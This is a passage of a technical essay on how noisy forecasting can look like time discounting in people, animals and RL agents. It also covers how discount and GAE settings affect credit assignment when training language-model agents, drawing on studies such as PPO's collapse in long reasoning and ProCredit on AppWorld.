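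An experiment by Jiang and colleagues falls between the two models. They tested UCT, a tree search like MuZero's but with an accurate simulator, on RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover uses an unreliable sensor to look for valuable rocks. The rover controls every step, but the search can try only a limited number of simulated paths. Searching to an intermediate depth earned the most reward with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulated paths per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of paths.

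## How noisy forecasts can look like impatience

A designer may lower an agent's discount factor because the agent's model predicts later steps badly. An agent can also correct for this itself by relying less on forecasts of more distant steps. The agent may then look impatient even if it values late rewards as much as early ones.

### A patient agent that can't see far

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that gives every future reward its full weight, so its γ is 1, but can't foresee rewards exactly. (The two economists circulated a first version of the model in 2017.)

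Let u be the true value of a reward t steps away. The agent simulates the reward and gets a signal s = u + ε, where ε is random noise that averages zero. The variance of the noise, v(t), grows with t because distant events are harder to simulate. The agent also has a prior, which is its belief about rewards of this kind before it simulates this one. The prior is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance V. Bayes' rule weights the signal and the prior by their reliability, so the agent's best estimate is

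μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + v(t)/V).

Over many forecasts the noise averages out, and the agent on average believes that the reward is worth

μ + D(t)(u − μ).

If each step of delay adds the same amount v to the noise variance, this gives

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = v/V.

This is the hyperbolic curve, with α in place of k. When μ is 0, the average estimate is D(t) times u, so D(t) acts as a discount curve even though the agent doesn't discount.

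If α = 0.1 and the delay is 20 steps, D is 1/3. If the prior variance is also 1, the noise variance is 2. An agent that took the signal at face value would have an average squared error of 2, and one that ignored it would have an error of 1. Weighting the signal by 1/3 reduces the error to 0.67, and no other weight gives a lower one. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (Gershman and Bhui, 2020) derives the formula that gives this error for the same model.

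The prior mean matters as much as the noise. The table shows the agent's average belief when μ is 1 and α is 0.1.

| True value | Now | In 10 steps | In 20 steps | In 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The first row looks like ordinary discounting. In the second, a small reward looks better the longer the agent has to wait for it. In the third, a harm 20 steps away looks mildly good. No discount factor between 0 and 1 could produce the third row, because discounting shrinks a loss but never turns it into a gain.

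Gabaix and Laibson expect the prior mean μ to be close to 0 for people, partly because good and bad events are both common and partly because people judge an option against what they would give up for it. If μ is 0, an agent with α = 0.3 values a reward of 3 in ten steps at 0.75 on average, so it usually takes a reward of 1 now. If μ were 1, it would value the later reward at 1.5 on average and usually wait.

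A driver who sees a pothole in the distance illustrates the effect of such errors. Swerving has a value of −2, and hitting this pothole has a value of −4. Most potholes are small, so the driver's prior for the value of hitting one has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, while the noise at that distance has a variance of 9. On average, the driver estimates the value of hitting this pothole as −1 − 3/10 = −1.3, which is better than −2, and so stays on course and hits it. This choice is myopic by the stated objective, and it results from the noisy forecast.

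The discount curve is hyperbolic only if the noise variance grows linearly with delay. Noise that is equally strong at every delay after the present gives a quasi-hyperbolic curve with γ = 1. An exponential curve requires the variance to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible for people.

In another version of the model, the agent's forecasts are incomplete rather than noisy. The value of a future event is the sum of N parts, but the agent simulates only n of them, so D = n/N. If an event has 20 parts and simulating each part takes one unit of effort per step of delay, an agent with 40 units can simulate all 20 parts of an event two steps away, but only four parts of an event ten steps away. D falls from 1 to 0.2.

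### How such an agent differs from an impatient one

A noisy forecaster shows the same preference reversals as a hyperbolic discounter, because its forecast of the nearer reward sharpens first. Unlike a sophisticated hyperbolic agent, it won't give up any reward to bind itself to its earlier choice. It expects its later forecasts to be better, so it prefers to remain free to change its choice.

A naive hyperbolic agent won't pay for the device either, so a refusal alone is weak evidence. Gabaix and Laibson argue that the two kinds of agent respond differently to experience. A person with a real self-control problem may eventually notice it and want a restraint, like a chess addict who deletes the game from a tablet. A noisy forecaster becomes more patient with experience but never comes to want a restraint. They note that few products on the market exist only to provide commitment, and that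 people in experiments want it only weakly and seldom pay for it.

The model also implies that people should be more patient when they have more time to think and better information, and that the same person's patience should vary across subjects. Gabaix and Laibson collect much evidence for this. In one experiment, people divided an unpleasant task between now and later, and those who had an extra hour to think chose more patiently. When researchers explained to older workers how delaying retirement raises Social Security payments, labour supply rose by four percentage points over the next year. People with higher IQ scores discount less. A person's discount rate in one area of life only weakly predicts their rate in another.

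Much of this evidence has other explanations. Intelligence may correlate with patience for reasons unrelated to forecasting, and workers who hadn't known the retirement rules were missing information, which is different from simulating the future noisily. The experiments that change one condition at a time are more informative.

### Monkeys, money and mental effort

In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) gave four rhesus monkeys two tasks in the same sessions. In the standard choice task, they chose between a small amount of fluid soon and a larger amount up to six seconds later. Hyperbolic curves fitted to these choices had a discount rate k between 0.38 and 0.77 per second, so a reward lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

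In the foraging task, a monkey could stay in a "patch" and receive fluid after 0.6 seconds, but each further stay gave less fluid. Leaving gave nothing and meant waiting 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds for a new, full patch. An animal that discounts steeply should stay too long, because the benefit of leaving comes late. All four monkeys left much earlier than their fitted discount curves predicted, and the rule that maximises fluid per second predicted their behaviour better. A monkey's impatience in one task on a given day also didn't predict its impatience in the other.

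Discount rates from the choice task therefore don't measure a general preference. It is less clear whether noise that grows with delay explains them. Blanchard and Hayden suggest that the monkeys didn't understand the choice task. A blank period after the reward made every trial equally long, so taking the smaller reward never brought the next trial sooner, and the monkeys may have missed this. One monkey still had the steepest curve after more than 10,000 training trials on the choice task, although the noise model would suggest that practice helps. In rats, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, found no such contrast between the tasks.

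Gershman and Bhui extended the model to explain why people are more patient about large sums. In their version, the agent can reduce the noise by thinking harder, and large rewards justify more effort. The hyperbolic parameter becomes

k = 1/(β|r|),

where r is the reward and β is how strongly the agent's effort responds to it. With β = 1, a reward of 10 has a k of 0.1 and keeps a third of its value after 20 steps. A reward of 100 has a k of 0.01 and keeps 83%. This result depends on an assumed formula for how much information the agent gathers, which already increases with the size of the reward. The finding that large sums make people patient therefore tests the model less severely than its predictions about how consistent their choices are.

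The first test used data from 1,382 people, who stated how much money in a month would be as good as a given sum now. The sum ranged from $20 to $2,000, and some participants had to write two or three sentences justifying their answer. Writing a justification made people more patient, mostly for small sums, possibly because they were already thinking hard about large ones. Justifications and larger sums both made answers vary less from person to person, as the model predicts.

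In a second data set, with 1,284 students, the model fitted choices better than six alternatives, including ordinary hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A new experiment with 221 people supported two further predictions about the spread of rewards, although a more flexible hyperbolic model fitted those choices best. All the choices in these studies were hypothetical.

The model implies that a distant loss should look smaller than it is, so people should want to postpone it, yet they sometimes prefer to get a loss over with. The effect of size is also reversed for losses. Gershman and Bhui acknowledge that their model can't explain this and suggest that dread of a coming loss plays a part.

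*Cognitive Load and Discounting* (Chen, 2021), an undergraduate thesis, tested losses more directly. Online participants chose whether to gain money today or in a month, and whether to lose money today or in a month, while they held a puzzle in mind. If harder puzzles add noise, they should make people take gains sooner and put losses off. With harder puzzles, participants took early gains slightly more often, but the effect was only marginally significant. Their choices about losses didn't change significantly, and neither did the gap between gains and losses. The harder puzzles lowered accuracy only from about 90% to 83%, so the extra load may have been too small to show an effect.

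### The same curve without any delay

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) presents a stronger challenge, using problems that involve no delay. Participants valued delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and also "atemporal mirrors" of the same problems, in which they would receive the money immediately but reduced a stated number of times. For example, $50 reduced by 4% 12 times in a row is worth $30.64. Time preference can't affect that answer, and any other valuation can only lose the participant money.

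Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Fitting a quasi-hyperbolic curve to these answers gave β = 0.85 and γ = 0.96. The researchers had built the 0.96 into the task, but the β below 1, which economists would normally read as a bias towards the present, came entirely from errors. Among 500 people who did both the mirrors and the real delays, answers to the two had a correlation of 0.34.

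Two further results link hyperbolic discounting to how difficult the choice is. With real delays, people who felt sure of their choices discounted almost exponentially. Discounting became more hyperbolic when people had to work out the amounts or dates from arithmetic problems under a time limit.

These findings support the general idea that errors can look like preferences, but they count against the version in which the errors come from imagining the future. Enke and colleagues conclude that models based on that version need to be reinterpreted. One option is to keep the mathematics but let t count the steps in a calculation, so that each further step adds noise whether or not any time passes. Consistent with this, people's uncertainty and the spread of their answers both grew with the number of steps.

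*Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that less certain people were less patient over short delays but more patient over long ones. This is harder to explain with the simple model with a prior mean of 0, because more noise in that model lowers the value of a positive reward at every delay. To produce both effects, the agent would have to discount a little even without noise and pull its estimates towards a middling value, which would lower its high valuations of near payments and raise its low valuations of distant ones.

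Forecasting noise doesn't neatly explain preference reversals either. Moving both payments further away made people slightly more patient, as a reversal requires. If noise caused this, we would expect a stronger effect in people who were unsure of their choices, but it was no stronger in them. The mirrors also showed the opposite effect.

Enke and colleagues attribute about 85% of the fall in impatience at longer delays to errors. This estimate doesn't measure how much errors contribute to people's overall impatience. The most confident people still discounted, so the experiments don't show that people would be perfectly patient if they made no errors.

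### From people to artificial agents

A value function can shrink its estimates without any built-in prior. Training on squared error moves a network's output for a given input towards the average of the returns that followed that input. Suppose half the corridors in a building lead a robot to a return of 3 and half to a return of −1. Each entrance has a worn sign that is right two times out of three. After a sign for 3, the average return is (2/3 × 3) − (1/3 × 1), or 1.67. After a sign for −1, it is 0.33. A well-trained network would output these averages, and a robot that gets 0 for staying out would enter the corridor in either case. If the signs were illegible, the network would output 1 for every corridor.

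Inputs often contain less information about distant outcomes than about near ones, so this shrinkage should usually increase with delay. This is an inference from how squared error works, and neither Gabaix and Laibson nor Gershman and Bhui tested their models on trained networks. The shrinkage also pulls estimates towards the average return in the training data, which needn't be near zero. An agent trained where most returns are high might therefore underestimate the risk of distant harm, and its behaviour would look as much like recklessness as impatience.

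If a planner adds up the rewards in its rollouts without correcting for noise, it makes erratic choices or exploits errors in its model, as in planner overfitting. It doesn't systematically undervalue late rewards, because as-if discounting comes from the correction.

If a planner did correct its rollouts in this way, the resulting curve would depend on how much the environment amplifies or shrinks errors. Suppose each simulated step adds to the predicted value an independent error with one tenth of the prior's variance, and the environment multiplies earlier errors by L. The formula for D(t) then gives these weights.

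| What happens to earlier errors | L | Weight at 20 steps | Weight at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fade, as with a ball settling in a bowl | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| They persist | 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| They grow, as with a pole tipping over | 1.1 | 0.045 | about 10⁻⁸ |

When forecast errors persist without growing or fading, the weight on an outcome follows Gabaix and Laibson's hyperbola as the outcome gets more distant. When errors fade, the weight eventually stops falling. When errors grow, each further step soon multiplies the weight by about 0.83, so the agent looks like an exponential discounter. Exponential growth in noise seems implausible for people, but it is normal for rollouts in an unstable system.

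### What behaviour alone can reveal

Gabaix and Laibson consider a researcher who studies their agent's choices and wrongly assumes that the agent discounts the future. They prove that the researcher's fitted discount curve will be D(t), scaled to equal 1 at zero delay, and that it will match the probability of every choice exactly. The researcher therefore could not discover the mistake by collecting more data of the same kind.

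Inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning aims to do, is harder still because it requires an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show how much the inference depends on that assumption. In their example, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy a benefit of 30. With hyperbolic weights and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1.

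A naive agent buys the gym membership but doesn't exercise. A sophisticated agent never buys it. A third kind, which Skalse and Abate call resolute, buys it and exercises as planned. All three have the same rewards and discount curve, so an observer who assumes the wrong kind of agent will infer the wrong rewards from its behavior.

Knowing the kind of agent and its discount curve doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent gives a reward one step away half the weight of an immediate one, and chooses an option more often the larger its advantage. The observer wants to tell apart two possible sets of rewards:

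| Reward now | Reward next step | Advantage of taking it now, weight 0.5 | Advantage of taking it now, weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | −0.6 |

The agent behaves identically in both cases, however long the observer watches. But a more patient agent, with a weight of 0.9, should take the first reward in one case and wait in the other. An assistant that inferred the rewards and then applied a higher γ to serve the person's long-run interests could therefore do the wrong thing.

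Skalse and Abate proved that this ambiguity is nearly unavoidable. They studied episodes of limited length and agents that choose better options more often, as in the example. In almost any such environment, any reward function can be replaced by another that leaves the observed agent's behaviour unchanged but changes the behaviour of an agent with a different weight on the first step of delay. If the two agents' discount curves agree on the first step and differ later, the problem still arises in some environments. The results also apply to fixed-depth planners, which give full weight to the next n steps and none to later ones ("bounded planning"). They establish that a misleading reward function exists, but not how often a learning algorithm would produce it.

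Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of wrong assumptions by simulating people whose rewards they knew. Of their three short-sighted planners, one used a lower γ, another looked only h steps ahead, and the third discounted hyperbolically. *It will be worth it, in the end* describes people combining the first two approaches, who discount at a stable exponential rate but count only what falls within an "attentional horizon".

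In the main test, a program observed up to 30 of a simulated person's actions and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. When it treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its results could be worse than the probabilities it started with. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than assuming the person was rational.

Some biased people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones did, but only to an observer who already had the correct model of how they plan. For instance, a far-sighted driver might merge into the same lane whether or not they like speed, because that is the best route either way. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals that preference.

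### Interventions that separate the causes

An observer who can change the agent's situation can gather more evidence about why it wrongly takes a smaller reward now. The table shows how each change should affect the agent under each possible cause, assuming that only one cause is present.

| Change | It values the later reward less | It forecasts the reward badly | It doesn't use its forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
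| Supply an accurate forecast | No change | Waits | No change |
| Lengthen the delay but keep the forecast equally easy | Becomes less patient | No change | No change |
| Make the forecast harder but keep the delay | No change | Estimate moves towards the average | No change |
| Add computation | No change | Becomes more patient if the errors are random | No change, unless the extra steps bring the forecast into the choice |
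| Make the later reward much larger | Eventually waits | Waits if the forecast reflects the increase | No change |

If a planner has a simulator, we can give it an accurate forecast by replacing the value function's estimate at the end of each rollout with the return that actually follows. It is harder to give people a forecast without also persuading them. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. That advice includes a recommendation as well as information, so following it doesn't prove that a poor forecast caused their impatience. A cleaner test would be to tell people the later outcome without recommending a choice.

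Lengthening the delay can also make the forecast harder. Even if the added steps before the reward are empty, a learned value function has to pass information back through more bootstraps, and its estimate may get worse. A tester can avoid this by giving the agent the exact later reward at both delays. The atemporal mirrors instead remove the delay and keep the difficulty. A similar test for an artificial agent could require it to work out an immediate reward through as many steps of calculation as a delayed one.

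Extra computation helps a noisy forecaster because averaging n independent simulations divides the noise variance by n. With α = 0.1, the weight on a reward 20 steps away rises from 0.33 with one simulation to 0.67 with four and 0.89 with 16. But simulations from the same learned model share its systematic errors, which averaging doesn't remove. An agent that still looks impatient after a thousand simulations may therefore have a biased model rather than a low discount factor. Tests that vary the number of simulations should also hold the planning depth fixed, since a deeper search could reach a reward the agent had previously missed.

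## How language-model training passes credit to early steps

Most language-model training sets γ to 1 and gives a single score at the end. For an agent, this means that only the last token of the whole run receives a reward, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes. Distance from that reward can still affect how training divides credit among the tokens.

### From one score to credit for each token

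After a checker scores a model's response, training raises the probability of some of the response's tokens and lowers that of others. The direction and size of each change depend on the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the result was than expected before that token. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, calculates advantages with a value function and limits how far one update can change the probabilities.

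When γ is 1 and answers are simply right or wrong, the value V(s) of an unfinished response is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly. Each new token changes that estimate by

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where the reward rₜ is zero until the last token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced, adds up the changes from a given token onwards and shrinks each by a factor λ per step:

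Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

(If γ is below 1, γλ replaces λ, and γ also multiplies V(sₜ₊₁) in the formula for δₜ.)

The final score R appears only in the last δ, so its weight for a token k steps before the end is λᵏ, often written λ^(T−t). At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the weight is 60% at 10 steps before the end, 0.6% at 100 and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000.

These weights look like a discount curve with a γ of 0.95. Collecting the terms shows where the rest of the weight goes:

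Aₜ = λᵏR + (1−λ)[V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λᵏ⁻¹V(sₜ₊ₖ)] − V(sₜ).

For any λ, the weights on the observed score R and on the later value estimates add up to 1. As in DreamerV3's λ-return, lowering λ moves weight from R to those estimates, which are forecasts of R. This does not create a preference for early reward, because the total weight stays the same, whereas lowering γ reduces it.

Suppose a token 100 steps before the end raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance stays at 0.8 until the last token settles the answer. The token's credit should be 0.3. The table shows the average credit it receives.

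| Value function | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Outputs 0.5 everywhere | 0.0018 | 0.3 |

An accurate value function fully replaces the lost signal, so at λ = 0.95 every response gives the early token a credit very close to 0.3. With a poor value function, the early token gets almost no learning signal at λ = 0.95. Setting λ to 1 gives the correct average of 0.3 in both cases, but the credit from any single response is then either +0.5 or −0.5, so training needs many responses to estimate that average.

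The value function often trains on targets computed with the same λ. When λ is 0.95, an early token's target consists almost entirely of the value function's own later estimates, so the final score has to pass back through many rounds of bootstrapping.

### PPO's collapse in long reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, describe what happens when these estimates are poor. They trained a language model to solve competition mathematics problems through long written reasoning. They followed common practice by setting λ to 0.95 and starting the value function as a copy of a reward model, a network that scores finished responses. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

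The answer checker was unlikely to score short responses higher, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages. The reward model had been trained to score only complete responses, and it gave lower scores to less complete ones. When it was used as a value function, its estimates therefore tended to rise as a response went on, and GAE credited each rise to the tokens before it. Early tokens got too much credit compared with late ones, which pushed the model towards short responses. The decay of the final score at λ = 0.95 then kept the value function from correcting its estimates for early tokens.

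Their remedy has two parts. Before reinforcement learning, they train the value function on responses from a fixed model, with λ = 1, until it predicts the scores well. During reinforcement learning, they keep λ at 1 for the value function's targets but allow a lower λ, such as 0.95, for the advantages. The score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and the gain depended on both parts. This fits the formula above, in which a low λ does little harm once the value function predicts well.

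Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be combined with any λ without biasing the policy's updates. Errors in V(sₜ) don't bias the updates, because GAE only subtracts V(sₜ), but errors in the value estimates for later states do, as the constant value function in the table shows.

The model stopped producing long reasoning because of errors in the value function. The discount factor γ was 1 throughout, so discounting did not shorten the responses, though the shortening alone might have suggested a low γ.

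### How well value functions separate good steps from bad

At λ = 1, the advantage reduces to R − V(sₜ). Every token in a response has the same R, so the value function alone determines which parts get more credit. The advantages of two neighbouring tokens differ only by the change in the value estimate between them.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well PPO's value function predicts changes in a response's chance of success. They stopped responses at nine points, had the model finish each one 128 times from every point, and counted the right answers. In one response, the false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the value function predicted a rise of 4 points. Across many responses, the value function predicted the direction of change correctly 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last,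 no better than chance.

One likely reason is that every part of a response has the same training target. *WEIR* (2026) shows that when γ and λ are both 1, the value estimate at every turn of an agent's run is trained towards the same noisy final score. It argues that the value function then memorises the wording of the reasoning instead of learning which decisions help. In principle, averaging over enough runs would still give each point in a run its correct value.

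Wang and colleagues changed the value function so that each token adds to or subtracts from a running total, measured in log-odds. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 7.0 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 8.4 points for one with 8 billion. The new value function still predicted direction poorly. In a controlled test it was right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary one trained with the same loss. Accuracy on the sign of the advantages improved much more, by 15 to 20 percentage points at later checkpoints, so getting the overall level of the value estimates right may explain more of the gain than better tracking of individual steps.

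A better forecast also helps when λ is 1 and the final score reaches every token in full. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave the value function information that the model couldn't see, such as the correct answer. In a sudoku task where the model filled in one cell per turn, a value function that could see the solved grid led to the best results, using no value function came second, and an ordinary value function came last. With λ = 1, the extra information could help only by making the credit less noisy.

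Venkatraman and colleagues kept λ at 1 in their main experiments, but in a side experiment they matched it to the length of the response. For a limit of 8,192 tokens they used

λ = 0.4^(1/8192) ≈ 0.999888,

which leaves the final score with about 40% of its weight at the first token. At λ = 0.95, it would have a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸². The tiny reduction from 1 clearly improved the results on a set of reasoning puzzles, with both ordinary and better-informed value functions, although each curve averages only two training runs. Earlier comparisons often tried only 1 and much lower values such as 0.95, so they may have missed the useful range.

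A λ below 1 can also affect the length of responses, according to Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. At λ = 0.95, the weights on the final score add up to at most 20, but PPO averages its loss over all the tokens. The average weight per token is therefore about 0.1 for a 200-token response and 0.01 for a 2,000-token one. As a result, PPO reinforces a correct answer, or penalizes a wrong one, more strongly when it is short. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on four problems it could never solve, with a score of −0.5 each time, its responses grew longer as its loss fell. The calculation assumes that value estimates change little from token to token, so it wouldn't hold for a value function that tracked the reasoning well.

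### The same credit for every step

Many developers avoid the problem by training without a value function. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is

A = (its score − the group's average score)/(the standard deviation of the group's scores).

If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a token 10,000 steps before the end gets as much credit as the last one. GRPO therefore doesn't discount, but it also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an attempt. If an agent makes 20 good tool calls and then one fatal mistake, training makes all 21 less likely.

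Over many attempts, this partly corrects itself. A good early step appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so on average training makes it more likely. But the training signal is noisy, and the noise tends to grow with the number of steps. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, even if some came close.

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with methods that can give each turn its own credit. GRPO did reasonably well on reasoning tasks with a single response, but it fell behind in number-guessing and sudoku games, where the agent took many turns and could earn rewards along the way. PPO did best in sudoku but poorly in Minesweeper. Liu and colleagues take the poor result as a sign that an accurate value function is hard to train.

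### What a discount of 5% per turn costs

Once each turn has its own credit, the designer has to decide whether to discount between turns. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, tested this choice on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated apps to carry out requests, such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and switching off all the other alarms. Automatic checks determine whether the agent has succeeded.

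ProCredit, their training method, runs these checks after every turn instead of only at the end. A turn's reward rₜ is half the change in the fraction of checks passed, and a successful attempt also earns R = 1 at its end. The return from turn t is

Gₜ = γ^(T−t)R + rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where T is the last turn. Each turn's credit is this return minus the average return over all turns in the group, plus an advantage for the whole attempt, calculated as in GRPO. With γ = 1, a turn gets more credit than the next one by exactly the reward for its own progress.

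Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight language models, with γ at 1 and at 0.95. They did the same with GiGPO, an earlier method that compares turns taken from the same state. In this experiment, two turns counted as starting from the same state if the model had already passed the same checks. The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks each model completed, averaged over three training runs.

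| Method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |
| GiGPO, γ = 1 | 64.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | 64.5 | 69.8 | 57.0 |

Discounting lowered ProCredit's performance by 3, 10 and 13 percentage points in the three models, with the largest drop in the largest model. In the two larger models, ProCredit outperformed GRPO without discounting but fell behind it with discounting.

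Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. At γ = 0.95, adding one turn before a reward cuts that reward's contribution to the credit of every earlier turn by 5%, whether the added turn was wasted or was needed to look up a password. In more than 90% of the groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit. When the researchers recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, that share fell to 5–16%.

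The agents duly learned to take fewer turns. These are the results for the model with 9 billion parameters:

| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The smallest model's attempts also got shorter, but its success rate fell by less than 1 percentage point on easy tasks, 5 on medium ones and 2 on hard ones.

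Some of this loss is expected under a discounted objective. Multiplying the success rate by 0.95 for each turn gives a rough discounted score. On medium tasks, the smallest model scores 0.245 when trained with discounting and 0.217 without it, so the faster, less reliable agent is better by this measure. It is myopic only relative to the stated objective of completing the task. But on hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model scores 0.028 when trained with discounting and 0.039 without it. Since discounting lowered even the discounted score, it must also have made learning less effective.

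### Where discounting helps

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduces GTPO, a method that trains a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. GTPO gives each turn its own reward, discounts rewards from later turns, and gives failed attempts partial credit if their code resembles that of successful ones. The average score on two mathematics benchmarks was 46.86% with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 and 46.18% with no discounting (γ = 1). Values of γ below 0.9 gave lower scores than either.

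This is weak evidence for discounting. The difference is small, and the scores given for γ = 1 are identical to those of another run in the paper without partial credit, so the comparison may mix the effects of discounting and partial credit. When Ding and colleagues added discounting without partial credit, the average fell from 46.18% to 45.29%.

Even if the gain is real, it doesn't contradict the AppWorld result, because GTPO's agents had at most three turns. At γ = 0.9, the final reward keeps 81% of its weight at the first of three turns. Over 31 turns, about the length of a hard AppWorld task, it keeps only 21% at the first turn, even with a higher γ of 0.95.

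Discounting is more clearly useful when the extra steps are wasteful. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. An agent that tries one number after another will eventually find it, so with γ = 1 it has little incentive to improve. Lower values of γ reduced the number of turns and led the model to discover binary search, which halves the range with each guess and needs at most six. GRPO can't provide this incentive when it treats the whole interaction as one action, which Liu and colleagues consider a drawback.

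Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to written reasoning. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful responses take L steps on average, its discounted return for γ close to 1 is approximately

p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)).

As γ approaches 1, the success rate p determines which policy is best, and response length matters only between policies with equal success rates. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible success rate and, among the policies that achieve it, the shortest successful responses.

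Small differences in the per-token discount factor γ can change which method training favours. Suppose a model can succeed 80% of the time with 1,000 tokens of reasoning or 60% of the time with 200. The longer reasoning has the higher discounted return only if γ is above 0.75^(1/800), or about 0.99964. At γ = 0.9999, the discounted returns are 0.72 for the longer reasoning and 0.59 for the shorter. At γ = 0.999, they are 0.29 and 0.49, so training would favour the less accurate method. Problems that need longer reasoning tend to have higher thresholds, so a γ that removes unnecessary reasoning from easy problems can also remove necessary reasoning from hard ones.

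In practice, Ayoub and colleagues discount only the reward for a correct answer, and the size of the discount depends only on the number of reasoning tokens. On several mathematics benchmarks, their models wrote substantially shorter responses and were about as accurate as models trained without discounting. The models trained with discounting also saw more responses during training, because the researchers gave both sets of models the same total number of tokens rather than the same number of responses. This extra training may have made up for some loss of accuracy caused by discounting.

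### From training settings to the model's own priorities

γ and λ determine the updates the network receives during training, and those updates make some actions more likely than others. The trained model no longer uses either number when it chooses an action. The settings alone therefore reveal little about the weight the model gives to later outcomes.

A low λ combined with a poor value function leaves early steps badly trained, so a model may start with a weak plan even if it can predict where the plan leads. The training signal causes this myopia, and better value estimates can fix it without changing the objective. GRPO gives every step the same credit, so it doesn't systematically underweight early steps, but noise in that credit can make them slow to improve. Some safety proposals deliberately withhold credit for later outcomes by training an agent only on an overseer's approval of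 each step.

Training with γ below 1 changes the objective, but it doesn't necessarily produce an agent that prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. Ayoub and colleagues point out that when the only reward comes at the end, discounting works much like a small penalty for each step. An agent that has learned to stop early may have a habit of brevity, expect that further work won't be worthwhile, or value later results less. The AppWorld experiment measured only task success and the number of turns, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

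The discount also depends on the number of turns or tokens, not on elapsed time. A tool call that takes a week reduces the agent's credit no more than one that takes a second, so a per-turn discount gives it no direct reason to avoid the slow call. A tester could check whether such training had made a model impatient in the ordinary sense by keeping the number of turns fixed and varying only how long the result takes to arrive. Training with γ = 1 removes the penalty for delay within a run, but it doesn't show that a model is patient, because the model can still pick up preferences about waiting from the human writing it learned from.

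## Whether language models act on the futures they write out

Before a language model acts, it often writes several paragraphs about what might happen next. Researchers can read these forecasts and check whether the model's choice follows from them. If a model correctly predicts that a move loses in four turns and then plays it anyway, it has failed to use its own forecast.

### Turning written reasoning into search trees

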